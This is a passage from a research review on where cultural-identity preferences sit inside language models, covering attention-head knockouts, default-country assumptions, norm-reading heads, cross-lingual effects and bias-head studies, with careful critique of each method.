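The evidence for a localised cultural preference would be strong if removing a few heads or neurons eliminated most of the preference margin on new prompts, while removing matched random sets or components found for unrelated tasks had little effect. This result should appear under zero ablation even if the model favours the same culture on every topic, and under resample ablation if the preference varies with the topic. After the removal, the model should still answer direct questions about the cultures. Copying the components' natural activations into a neutral run should also transfer most of the preference. The activations should be natural because artificially large ones could create a preference that the components don't normally supply.

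Components that back each other up would show a different pattern. Each would contribute strongly and directly to the preference, but removing any one would weaken it only slightly, and removing them together would weaken it far more than the sum of the individual effects. If removing two or three such components together eliminates the preference, it is still localised.

If a preference were distributed, it would shrink gradually as experimenters removed more components. In the 300-head model, halving the margin requires removing 150 heads, and removing any two together reduces it by no more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither removing nor transferring a small set of components would change the preference much, whichever ranking method chose the set, even though the same search would detect a planted effect of moderate size. Subtracting a shared direction might still eliminate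 the preference in one step.

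## Attention heads that link a cultural item to an identity

Floro and Benedetto's study of "cultural binding heads" is the most direct test so far of whether these preferences come from a few components. Binding means connecting a cultural item, such as Feng Shui or the festival of Holi, with the identity it belongs to. In each model they tested, they found two or three attention heads that help turn this connection into a choice between people. Blocking one specific link in those heads reduced the influence of a cultural tie on the choice by 9% to 23%, while blocking the same link in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

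The study covers the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B, Mistral NeMo 12B (Nemo for short), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The base versions have only gone through pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text. The instruct versions have been trained further to follow instructions.

### The questions behind the test

The festival question about Feng Shui comes from N4, the cultural-appropriation part of a larger test suite. Wang and colleagues collected scenarios for N4 by hand from websites on cultural appropriation, 67 for culturally significant items and 67 for neutral ones. They then reworded these scenarios to reach 2,000 questions.

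The question writers kept to cases they considered clear, in which someone from a dominant group would gain materially from a subordinated group's practice. For example, people disagree about whether anyone may teach yoga, so the question is whether a Hindu or a Christian should give a well-paid talk about their personal experience of yoga's religious side. Other questions are about who should avoid a practice. According to the answer key, the Caucasian American, not the Lakota tribal member, should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize.

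Wang and colleagues call the ability to make such distinctions difference awareness. Suppose that on the culturally significant questions a model gives the correct answer $A$ times, picks the wrong group $B$ times and treats the groups alike $C$ times. On the neutral questions, it wrongly picks the first group $D$ times and the second $E$ times. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

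DiffAware falls when a model misses a distinction, and CtxtAware falls when it draws one where none is due.

Models still miss many of these distinctions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports DiffAware scores on N4 of 32.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 44.0% for Gemma-2-9B, 62.7% for Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi-K2.6 and 39.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Most of the errors are missed distinctions. Gemma's overall accuracy on N4 was 70.75%, which implies that it answered about 97.5% of the neutral questions correctly.

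All of this work relies on a narrow set of scenarios. Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that N4's identities are mainly US-centred and reflect a Western view of which cultural items belong to which identities. *DART* (2026), which trained a model to answer such questions better, reports that no large benchmark from an independent source exists yet.

### Matched and mismatched prompts

To isolate the effect of a cultural tie, Floro and Benedetto compared pairs of prompts about the same cultural item. Each prompt offers two people as options (a) and (b), and option (c) is that either would do. In a matched prompt about Holi, the Hindu spring festival, one person has an identity associated with Holi and the other does not. In the mismatched prompt, neither person does. The 847 pairs cover 66 items and 77 identities.

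The score for a prompt is

$$S=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(a)+P(b)}$$

which is positive when the model favours "either" over naming someone. The pairing effect is the difference between the two prompts:

$$\Delta S=S_{\text{matched}}-S_{\text{mismatched}}$$

In the instruct version of Mistral-7B, the average score is 6.43 for mismatched prompts and 2.98 for matched ones, so $\Delta S$ is −3.45. The odds in favor of "either" are about 620 to 1 when neither person has a tie to the item and about 20 to 1 when one of them does, which is a reduction by a factor of $e^{3.45}$, or about 31. "Either" is still much more likely in matched prompts, so a large pairing effect doesn't mean that the model usually picks the related person.

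Not every model answers "either" by default. In matched prompts, the average scores correspond to a probability for "either" of about 69% in Gemma, 19% in Llama and 13% in Nemo. Even when neither person has a tie to the item, the probability is only 39% in Llama and 27% in Nemo. These two models tend to name one of the two people whatever the item is, and a cultural tie makes them do so a little more.

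How often a model's top answer is the related identity also depends on the set-up. The related identity was Llama's top answer in 61% of matched prompts and Gemma's in 26%, but Gemma did better than Llama when Zhang and colleagues used N4's own questions. Comparing two prompts about the same item is therefore safer than drawing conclusions from one model's overall rate.

Floro and Benedetto randomised whether the related person was option (a) or (b), but they always made "either" option (c). The subtraction also removes any constant bias toward the letter (c), but if that bias varies with the people named in the options, some of it remains in $\Delta S$.

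### Finding the heads

Floro and Benedetto began their search by describing each head's attention pattern with three features. They trained a logistic regression on these features to tell matched prompts from mismatched ones, using an L1 penalty, which penalizes the size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. They repeated the procedure on five splits of the data (folds) and kept the heads that the regression selected in at least three.

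That left two or three heads per model, all between 20% and 38% of the way through the network. This position is plausible because by then a model has had enough layers to identify the item and the identities but has not yet selected an answer.

The small number of heads is partly a product of the method. When several features carry the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. If ten heads responded to the match in much the same way, the regression could select a different pair in each fold, and the three-fold rule would discard most of them. Floro and Benedetto also point out that, because they looked only at where heads attend, they would miss a head that attends broadly but writes a strong signal into the residual stream.

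A head can predict whether a prompt is matched without influencing the answer. To test for influence, Floro and Benedetto used edge knockout to block each selected head's attention from the related identity (such as "the Hindu person") to the item (such as "Holi"). As a control, they blocked the same heads' attention from the unrelated identity to the item.

The paper acknowledges some circularity, since the heads were selected on the matched–mismatched distinction and then tested on it. The control edge reduces this concern because the selection did not favor heads with one edge that mattered and another that did not.

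### What the knockout removed

The table gives the size of the pairing effect before and after the knockout. L8H16 means head 16 of layer 8.

| Model | Heads | Instruct version | Change | Base version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | L8H16, L9H23, L12H9 | 3.45 → 2.64 | −23.5% | 0.044 → 0.040 | −9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | L11H14, L13H13, L16H15 | 1.95 → 1.69 | −13.2% | 0.192 → 0.165 | −13.8% |
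| Llama-3.1-8B | L7H7, L8H17 | 0.98 → 0.82 | −16.4% | 0.049 → 0.042 | −14.5% |
| Nemo-12B | L8H9, L10H24 | 0.91 → 0.80 | −12.3% | 0.103 → 0.085 | −17.4% |

Blocking the control edge made the pairing effect 5% to 6% larger in the instruct models. Floro and Benedetto also drew random heads from the same layers 100 times for each instruct model. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, with a standard deviation of at most 1.0%. None of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads.

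These controls show that the selected heads matter much more than typical heads in their layers. However, the random comparison is lenient. The selected heads stood out for how they attend, whereas a random head may barely attend from the identity to the item, so blocking that link would change little. A harder test would use random heads that attend equally strongly from the identity to the item.

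In Mistral, the knockout reduced the effect of a cultural tie from 3.45 to 2.64 on the log scale, so a tie now divides the odds of "either" by about 14 instead of 31. This is a reduction of just under a quarter on the log scale, where the contributions of heads and neurons add up, though it looks like more than half on the odds scale. In the other instruct models, the factor dividing the odds started lower and fell less, from 7.0 to 5.4 in Gemma, from 2.7 to 2.3 in Llama and from 2.5 to 2.2 in Nemo.

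The share varies between items too. On the five Holi pairs, Mistral's pairing effect fell from 6.00 to 3.95, a drop of 34%.

Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads. If all of them contributed equally, three would account for about 0.3% of the pairing effect, so 23.5% is a high concentration. But the effect is not localised to a few heads, because 76% to 91% of it survived across the eight models.

### Which person the model picks

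The score $S$ adds the probabilities of the two people together, so a model that always named the wrong person would score the same as one that always named the right one. Floro and Benedetto therefore measured direction separately. If $R$ is the related identity, its share of the probability that goes to the two people is

$$P(R\mid\{a,b\})=\frac{P(R)}{P(a)+P(b)}$$

and a model with no preference between them would give 0.5. In matched prompts, the instruct versions of Mistral, Nemo, Llama and Gemma gave 0.739, 0.733, 0.664 and 0.599.

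The knockout lowered these shares by 0.082, 0.032, 0.041 and 0.016. Mistral still gave the related person 65.7% of the probability. The knockout removed about 34% of the excess over 0.5 in Mistral, 25% in Llama, 16% in Gemma and 14% in Nemo. Blocking the control edge never lowered the share. So the heads affect which person the model favours as well as whether it names anyone, but here too most of the preference remained.

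Some of the remainder passes through MLP neurons. Floro and Benedetto estimated how strongly each neuron in the instruct models pushed directly towards the related person's letter, and lowered the scores of neurons that pushed the same way on neutral prompts, where neither person deserves an advantage. They kept the 200 neurons with the clearest signal, then mean-ablated those that pushed most strongly towards the related person.

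Ablating 40 such neurons lowered the related person's share by 0.078 in Mistral, 0.033 in Nemo and 0.032 in Llama, and had no significant effect in Gemma. Ablating 40 neurons from an opposing group, which pushed away from the related person, raised the share by 0.029 in Llama but did little in the other models.

Floro and Benedetto then combined the two interventions in the three models where the neurons had an effect, using 40 neurons for Mistral and 20 for the other two. The joint effect was 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the heads alone. It was 8% to 13% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, although this shortfall was only marginally significant in Mistral. A small shortfall is expected if some of the neurons read the heads' output. Backup components would have made the joint effect larger than the sum.

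By these figures, the heads and neurons together account for about 59% of the directional preference in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 23% in Nemo. Mistral comes closest to having a localised preference, since three heads and 40 of its more than 450,000 neurons account for over half of its lean towards the right person. Floro and Benedetto call this analysis exploratory. They found that ablating the neurons changed little on held-out neutral questions, but a comparison with random neurons would be a stronger test of whether these particular ones matter.

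### Whether the mechanism forms in pre-training

Floro and Benedetto selected the heads in the instruct models and then blocked the same heads in the base versions. The pairing effect fell significantly in all four base models. They conclude that the mechanism emerges in pre-training and that instruction tuning amplifies it.

The knockout has no practical effect on what Mistral's base version answers. A cultural tie divides the model's odds of "either" by about 1.045, and the knockout lowers that factor to 1.041, a 9% reduction in an effect of 0.044 in log-odds. The base models spread their probability almost evenly over the three letters. An exactly even spread gives $S=\log\tfrac12$, or −0.69, and their average scores in matched prompts lie between −0.57 and −0.85.

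The effect in the base models is also hard to separate from noise. Floro and Benedetto did not run the random-head comparison on these models because the signal was too small for the comparison to be sensitive. In Llama's base version, blocking the control edge changed the pairing effect by +11.8%, which was not statistically significant but was nearly as large in size as the −14.5% change from the knockout. When the base models answered the original N4 questions, blocking the heads in Mistral raised accuracy on the culturally significant ones by 2.2 percentage points, though it would be expected to lower it.

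The word "amplifies" could also mislead. The pairing effect is 9 to 79 times as large in the instruct versions as in the base versions, but the corresponding effect on direct questions about which person has the tie to the item is also 9 to 47 times as large. Much of the growth may therefore be unrelated to cultural choices. Instruction tuning could have taught the models to commit to one lettered option, whatever the question.

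The figures on direction are better evidence for an origin in pre-training. In the base versions, the knockout removed about 33% of the excess over 0.5 in Mistral, 25% in Llama, 19% in Gemma and 15% in Nemo, almost the same fractions as in the instruct versions. Rounding affects these figures, since the largest excess in a base model is only 0.054, but four close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They are consistent with the idea that pre-training sets up the link between item and identity, and later training makes the whole output more decisive.

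The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim. The heads seem to serve the same function before and after instruction tuning, but a cultural tie hardly affects the base models' choices. Wang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning raised both DiffAware and CtxtAware in the five models whose versions they could compare, which suggests that much of the behaviour appears only with instruction tuning.

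### Turning the heads up

If the link matters, strengthening it should have the opposite effect to blocking it. Floro and Benedetto multiplied its strength by a factor $\alpha$, where 0 is the knockout, 1 leaves the model unchanged and higher values amplify the link. The table shows how much the pairing effect changed in the instruct models.

| $\alpha$ | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
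| 0 | −23% | −13% | −16% | −12% |
| 0.5 | −9% | −5% | −5% | −6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | +8% | +5% | +2% | +8% |
| 3 | +9% | +7% | −2% | +11% |

General damage from the intervention would not easily explain this graded response, because damage would not make the effect larger at $\alpha=2$. But the curve flattens quickly. In Mistral, tripling the link increases the effect by less than half as much as removing the link reduces it. In Llama, the effect instead drops below its starting value at $\alpha=3$. In Llama's base version, the effect also falls between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$, from 9% above its starting value to 2% above.

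The changes in the models' answers were small. On N4, doubling or tripling the link raised accuracy on culturally significant questions by 1.3 to 2.6 points, or 13 to 26 more correct answers out of a thousand. Accuracy on neutral questions fell by less than a point in every model except Llama. At $\alpha=5$ the gain reached 2.2 to 4.2 points, but the models also began to distinguish between groups on neutral questions. Llama's accuracy on neutral questions fell by 5.0 points, more than twice its gain on culturally significant ones. Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's heads mostly retrieve the association, and that part of the decision depends on pathways their search missed.

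Other interventions change the same answers much more. Zhang and colleagues asked models an N4 question, then told them to make sure their answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes, and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B's DiffAware fell from 32.6% to 0.8% and Gemma's from 44.0% to 26.2%. When the models instead had to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering, Gemma's score rose to 69.3% and Llama's to 39.8%. *DART* used training to raise Llama-3-8B's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%.

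These comparisons show that the choice between naming someone and saying "either" can change by tens of points, while adjusting the heads changes it by two or three. They don't show where the answer normally comes from. It would be useful to know whether the instruction about stereotypes weakens the heads' link from identity to item or leaves it intact and acts later in the network.

### Knowledge or preference

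Floro and Benedetto also asked the models directly which identity is associated with the item, using the same matched and mismatched pairs. They calculated a knowledge effect $\Delta K$ with the same formula as $\Delta S$. It was 3.5 to 5 times as large as the pairing effect in the instruct models and 3.3 to 6 times as large in the base models. They conclude that the models contain far more knowledge than they use in their decisions, and that the limiting step is routing that knowledge to the decision.

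The "three to six times" figure is a ratio of shifts in log-odds, and its size depends on that scale. Measured by top answers instead, Mistral's choice was the related identity in 85% of the direct questions and 27% of the decisions, a ratio of about three. For Nemo, the figures were 93% and 71%, a ratio of only 1.3. Every model shows a gap, but "three to six times" overstates how often Llama and Nemo link an item to an identity when asked directly but don't choose that identity in a decision.

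It is also debatable whether the gap is a bottleneck. A model could link Feng Shui to Chinese identity and still treat two equally experienced presenters alike, which most fairness benchmarks have rewarded. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument, that models can recognise relevant differences but default to the simpler rule of equal treatment when they have to recognise a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. The large gains from splitting the question in two support this account, though not for every model, since Qwen3-8B did worse on N4 with the split.

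If the heads are specific to the preference, the direct answers should remain intact when the heads are blocked. Whether they did when Floro and Benedetto blocked the heads is more important for determining where the preference arises.

| Instruct model | Change in decision effect | Change in knowledge effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | −26.6% |
| Nemo-12B | −12.3% | −12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | −31.1% |
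| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | −4.8% |

In three of the four models, the knockout hurt knowledge at least as much as the decision. In every base version it hurt knowledge more, by up to 42.1% in Mistral. These heads seem to help match an item to an identity, and any later decision can use that match, so they are poor candidates for the source of a preference in the strict sense.

Floro and Benedetto also repeated their selection procedure on the direct questions. It returned all the original heads in every model except the instruct version of Gemma, and in some models it added one more. In Llama, it added head 14 of layer 11. Blocking this head along with the other two increased the loss of knowledge from 31.1% to 43.5% and the loss in the decision effect from 16.4% to 19.8%. The original search had therefore missed at least one head that contributes to the decision.

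Gemma is the exception because of head 15 of layer 16. Adding it to the other two heads increased the loss in the decision effect from 10.1% to 13.2%, but the loss of knowledge only from 4.5% to 4.8%. It is the only head in the study that seems to contribute more to the decision than to the knowledge. But it adds only about 0.06 in log-odds, and Gemma hardly uses the association in its decisions. When the instruct version of Gemma named someone in a matched prompt, it chose the related person 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. When it named someone in answer to a direct question, it was right 95% of the time.

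If the heads mostly recognise the match, something else must determine how much weight the match gets against equal treatment. Zhang and colleagues looked for this mechanism in MLP neurons, using related questions about affirmative action. They told models that a question called for either equal treatment or recognising a difference, and selected the 100 neurons per layer that responded most strongly to the change in instruction. Ablating the neurons associated with difference lowered DiffAware by 14.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 for random neurons. Ablating those associated with equal treatment lowered accuracy on neutral questions by 20.4 points, compared with 0.4 for random neurons.

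These effects are larger than Floro and Benedetto's, but they come from much larger interventions. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 neurons per layer separately for each question, which comes to 3,200 per question in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 2,000 questions, the difference-related sets in that model included 44,503 different neurons, so they are not a small fixed set. Some of these neurons may respond to the label rather than to the fairness judgement, since the two conditions differed only in the label the experimenters supplied.

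### What carries the rest

Floro and Benedetto describe the 9% to 23% loss as a lower bound on how much the heads they studied contribute. Later layers may have compensated for the blocked link, in which case the heads' direct contribution is larger than the measured loss. The knockout also didn't prevent each head from passing on information by other routes, for example by attending to the item from the end of the prompt. To the extent that these explanations are right, they strengthen the case that the preferences come from a few attention heads and neurons.

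The search could also have missed other heads, including those that attend diffusely and those that an L1 penalty drops as redundant. Including them would raise the share that attention heads explain but also lengthen the list of components. The unexplained three-quarters or more could support either answer, depending on whether it runs through the same few heads or many others.

Path patching, which Floro and Benedetto name as the next step, could help tell these apart. It is a form of activation patching that follows a signal from one component to another along a chosen route, so it could measure what the heads write directly, before later layers respond. A simpler experiment would rank all the heads by the effect of blocking them, then block them in growing groups to see whether removing most of the pairing effect takes ten heads or two hundred.

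Either result would apply only to choices where the prompt names both an item and a person who belongs with it. When a model picks eggs over porridge for breakfast in an unnamed country, the prompt contains no identity for these heads to link to the food, so that preference must arise in a different way.

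## The default country and the heads that read a stated norm

A question about breakfast or a birthday present often mentions no country, so the model has to assume one. In *The Culture Within*, researchers from the University of Michigan, the University of Toronto and LG AI Research measured which country Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B assume. They then looked for the attention heads through which a sentence about local custom changes the answer.

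The 9,261 scenarios come from the Cultural Atlas, a collection of country profiles. In one scenario, a guest hands the host of a birthday party a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. According to the profile of Indonesia, people there don't open gifts immediately, so advice to set the present aside counts as aligned. Two other language models judged the free-form answers and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

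### What a model assumes when the prompt names no country

When the prompt named no country, the share of aligned answers was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for scenarios from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The researchers read 45 of the misaligned answers about other countries. In 44 of them, the models recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with the documented one. The models typically advised direct, punctual and informal manners, such as calling a colleague by their first name.

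The gap was much smaller when the models chose between two written options, at 11.2 points in Qwen, 7.9 in Llama and −1.4 in Gemma. Gemma has a strong default country when it writes advice but does not favour English-speaking countries when it is shown both customs, so a default country need not produce a cultural identity preference. The wording of the options may have contributed to this result, since Gemma chose the documented option 78% of the time when it was not told the country.

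To look for the default inside the network, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They did this once without a country, giving a state $h_0$, and once with a sentence naming the scenario's country, giving $h_c$. The size of the shift is

$$\sigma=\frac{\lVert h_c-h_0\rVert}{\lVert h_0\rVert}$$

If a model already assumes a country, naming that country should change little. The researchers measured the shift from naming a country about halfway through each model, at layers they had fixed using separate records. Of all 75 countries, the United States had the smallest average shift in all three models. Its shift was 52% of the average for the 70 non-Anglophone countries in Llama, 54% in Gemma and 73% in Qwen. Canada and the United Kingdom were among the four smallest in every model, but New Zealand ranked 31st in Gemma, so the default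 is centred on the United States and doesn't cover the English-speaking world evenly.

Countries with larger shifts also gained more aligned answers when the prompt named them, with rank correlations of 0.56 in Llama, 0.49 in Gemma and 0.65 in Qwen. Without the five Anglophone countries, the correlations were still 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59.

The researchers conclude that a model given no country behaves as if it had been given the United States. This somewhat overstates the result, because naming the United States still moved Qwen's internal state almost three-quarters as far as naming a typical country did. Part of that movement may come from adding any sentence to the prompt, which the researchers could have measured by adding one with no information about place. Each country's average also comes from its own scenarios, so the American figure reflects American situations as well as the country's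 name. Naming all 75 countries in the same scenarios would separate the two effects.

In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether the models' internal states are similar for countries with similar cultures. They averaged the states for each country, subtracted the mean over all countries and calculated the cosine distance between every pair. For the 43 countries in the World Values Survey, they compared these distances with differences in how residents answered questions about family, religion, trust and other topics. The correlations were 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen, and they fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44 after the researchers removed the effect of geography. So the states carry some information about cultural similarity, although part of the correlation may come from the scenarios, which describe each country's own customs. The comparison provides no evidence about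 which country is the default.

Other methods don't always point to the United States. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' answers with countries' scores on a set of cultural dimensions. Five models were closest to the United States, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. *CulTrace* (2025) tried to read the relevant culture from models' internal states while they answered cultural questions. In a small Gemma model, the United States wrongly came up regardless of the question, but in a Llama model it was Japan. These tasks differ from giving etiquette advice, so the results can all be correct, but only if a model's default country depends partly on the task.

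### How a stated norm reaches the answer

A prompt can override the model's assumptions by stating a custom. The researchers tested this with false statements, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. They call an answer resistant if it still matches the documented custom. Llama's answers were resistant in 17.6% of cases, Gemma's in 16.2% and Qwen's in 42.9%. When the prompt named the country but stated no custom, 58.2%, 63.2% and 74.5% of their answers, respectively, matched the documented custom. In one case, Llama answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but gave the opposite answer when the prompt stated the opposite custom.

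To find where the false norm takes effect, the researchers stopped every position after the user's message from attending to the norm, in one window of layers at a time (an edge knockout). They measured the change in the margin, here the log-odds of the documented answer over the one that follows the false norm. Blocking the norm in every layer raised the margin by 12.5 in Llama and 22.4 in Gemma. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama raised the margin by 6.3, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of 48 in Gemma raised it by 10.2, about half the full effect in each model. No other window raised it by more than 1.5 in Llama or 3.4 in Gemma.

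The models then wrote full answers to 400 new records. Blocking the norm in every layer raised resistance from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, close to the rates on the same records when the prompt stated no norm. Blocking it only in the band produced 73% of that gain in Llama and 86% in Gemma. Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers added only about two points. Blocking the country or an equally long part of the situation did not reliably raise resistance, so the effect is specific to the norm.

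Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers instead erased the norm by overwriting the states at its tokens with the average state of the situation text. Erasing it after layer 24 of 64 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, but erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance only to 54.5%, because much of the norm had already been copied to other positions. This uptake was more gradual than in the other two models. There are no results for Qwen's individual heads.

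The researchers found a single feature in Qwen that predicted resistance almost as well as the full state did. But switching it on raised resistance only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off had no effect, so the feature mostly reflects a decision that other parts of the network produce.

### Eight heads in Llama, a wider set in Gemma

The band contains 128 heads in Llama and 96 in Gemma. Using 200 exploratory records, the researchers blocked the norm in one head at a time and ranked the heads by the change in the margin. They then blocked the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads together and chose the smallest set that had at least half the effect of blocking the whole band. This set had eight heads in each model. The table shows the resistance rates on the other 400 records.

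| Where the norm is blocked | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Eight random heads in the band | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| Eight selected heads | 46.5% | 23.5% |
| Whole band | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| All layers | 58.0% | 66.5% |

In Llama, eight of the model's 1,024 heads account for nearly all of the band's effect and 71% of the effect of blocking the norm everywhere. The behaviour is localised, far more so than the pairing effect, of which the binding heads account for 9% to 23%. The random control is as lenient as it was for the binding heads, but that can't explain why eight heads have almost as much effect as all 128 in the band.

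In Gemma, the eight selected heads produce only 21% of the band's gain in resistance, and the researchers conclude that the other heads do most of the reading. But measured by the margin, these eight heads account for 57% of the band's effect, compared with 80% for the eight in Llama. The two measures can differ because a change in the margin doesn't always change the answer. If the false norm leads by 8, raising the margin by 6 leaves the answer the same, while raising it by 10 reverses it. The 21% may therefore understate what these heads contribute, though the 57% may overstate it because it comes from the records used to choose the heads.

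The effect is less concentrated in Gemma than in Llama on both measures. But a fairly small set of heads could still account for most of the effect in Gemma if some heads compensate for others.

In Llama, blocking the top 16 heads raised the margin by 7.1, but blocking all 128 raised it by only 6.4. The other 112 heads may together push the margin 0.7 towards the documented answer, in which case blocking them as well would lower it by that amount. The ranking puts the heads that most favour the false norm first, so heads that push the other way would join the set later. Interactions between heads could also contribute, as could chance, since the excess appears on the records used for the ranking. The researchers did not test the 16 heads on written answers.

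### Why the default is harder to locate

The norm-reading heads carry the stated norm, and the knowledge it overrides remains available to the model. Blocking the norm in every layer raised resistance from 25.5% to 88.9% on records that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, but only from 7.3% to 13.9% on records it had answered incorrectly. Gemma showed the same pattern.

How much the instruction influences the models depends on how it is presented. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, resistance fell to between 5% and 8% in all three models. When the user added that they weren't sure it was right, resistance rose to 43% in Llama, 60% in Gemma and 91% in Qwen. The researchers did not test whether these cues change what Llama's eight heads pass on or how later layers use it.

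Edge knockout can't locate the components that produce the default country. It blocks attention to chosen tokens, such as those stating a norm, but the default appears when the prompt doesn't mention a place, so there are no relevant tokens to block. Researchers would have to ablate heads or neurons directly and see whether the model stops treating the United States as the usual setting. *The Culture Within* doesn't include this experiment.

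The default goes with a difference in the model's overall state that persists through much of the network. The correlation between a country's shift and the benefit of naming it was positive at 14 of 17 sampled layers in Llama, 18 of 25 in Gemma and 32 of 33 in Qwen. A few early components could still produce this lasting difference by adding to the residual stream. The evidence therefore supports the view that reading a stated norm is localised in Llama and that a broad shift in internal state underlies the default, but it doesn't show how many components cause that shift.

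Fine-tuning also suggests that the two are separate. The researchers trained Llama on good answers to prompts that named only the country. For countries seen in training, aligned answers to these prompts rose from 58.6% to 70.4%, but resistance to false norms fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. The default also changed. On test prompts without a country, aligned answers rose from 43.1% to 64.6%, perhaps because the model had learned to infer the custom from the scenario's wording.

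When the researchers added examples that corrected false norms, resistance rose to 85.4%. The band's share of the norm's effect on the margin fell from 52% to 25% in Llama and from 49% to 3% in Gemma, so even a localised route can lose much of its importance with training. But the correction also reduced Llama's compliance with genuine requests to depart from a custom, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on, from 74.9% to 25.6%.

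### The pull of the prompt's language

All the prompts in *The Culture Within* were in English, so the American default could partly come from the language of the prompts. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that when a question named no country, the jurisdiction chatbots assumed was linked to the language of the question. English was less tied to a single country than the other languages were.

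Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) traced a similar effect through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-27B in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. They took multiple-choice questions about everyday life, removed the country names and asked them in eight languages, each associated with a country, such as Mexico for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream to see which option the model would choose if it stopped there, and noted which countries that option belonged to.

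The models' choices shifted towards the language's own country mainly in the later layers, around layers 22 to 25 of 32 in Llama, 30 to 35 of 46 in Gemma and 30 to 31 of 36 in Qwen. To check that a country wasn't just becoming more popular in every language, Resck and colleagues fitted a line to each country's share of the choices across layers, separately for each language. In Llama, every country's share except Algeria's rose fastest in the country's own language. In Qwen and Gemma, the country's own language ranked first or second for how fast the share rose in six of the eight countries. From the first layer to the last, a country's share grew more in its own language than in the others, by 4.4 percentage points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen.

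One exception is that Algerian answers rose more with English prompts than with Arabic ones in Llama and Gemma. Another is that American answers rose fastest in all three models when the prompt was in Arabic, so a pull towards the United States competes with the effect of the prompt's language. Some gains went neither to the United States nor to the country of the prompt's language. For instance, Chinese answers rose strongly in Gemma when the prompt was in Indonesian.

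These results show when the preference becomes readable, but it may form earlier. Early layers don't store information in the form that the output step uses, so a preference formed at layer 10 could be unreadable until layer 22. Resck and colleagues did not patch activations between languages, but they recommend doing so to find the cause. Until someone does, the late rise is weak evidence that late heads or neurons produce the preference.

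Stating a nationality did little to make answers agree across languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama scored 0.41 without a nationality and 0.42 on average when the prompt told it to answer as a person from a particular country. Gemma improved more, from 0.58 to 0.62. Weaker comprehension in some languages can also cause disagreement, so these scores don't measure the pull alone.

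Resck and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the answer that most languages agreed on. Llama's agreement rose to 0.48, but its accuracy on direct questions about the eight countries fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. The researchers suggest that the training disturbed representations that Llama also uses for cultural knowledge. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points in Gemma and 0.3 in Qwen, and a gentler version of the training avoided most of Llama's loss. Training can therefore change how a model responds to language without losing much of its knowledge.

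## Attention heads blamed for bias between groups

The view that a few components produce a model's bias between groups goes back to research on gender in GPT-2. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated each attention head and neuron as a possible mediator, a step through which a change in the prompt reaches the output. They used a form of activation patching to measure how much each changed the model's gender preference, and concluded that a few heads and neurons produce the bias.

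Later researchers have qualified this result even for GPT-2. Yan and colleagues found that the combined effect of its heads on gender bias differs from the sum of their individual effects. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) found that the components responsible for bias often change when the sentence changes, and that disabling them usually harms other abilities too.

Most of this research is about biases similar to preferences between cultural identities, but not those preferences themselves. A model that calls men more trustworthy than women is choosing between groups, but not between cultures. A model that completes "Afghan people are so" with "poor" is describing one nationality without being given another to choose. Studies of preferences between cultural identities use the same methods, which can go wrong in the same ways.

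### Scoring heads and removing the top ones

Most current studies score every head for its contribution to biased answers, zero the heads with the highest scores, and measure the bias again.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked eight models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and told them either to answer immediately or to think step by step. In single questions, step-by-step reasoning cut the unfairness score by 62% to 92%, depending on the model. To explain the difference, they proposed that certain heads in the last layer generate bias when the model answers directly and are inactive when it reasons.

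The DiffHeads method sorts a model's answers into fair and unfair ones, then ranks the heads by how closely their output aligns with the opening tokens of each answer. It keeps the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. Zeroing these heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reduced unfairness by an average of 49.4% in direct answers and 40.3% in step-by-step ones.

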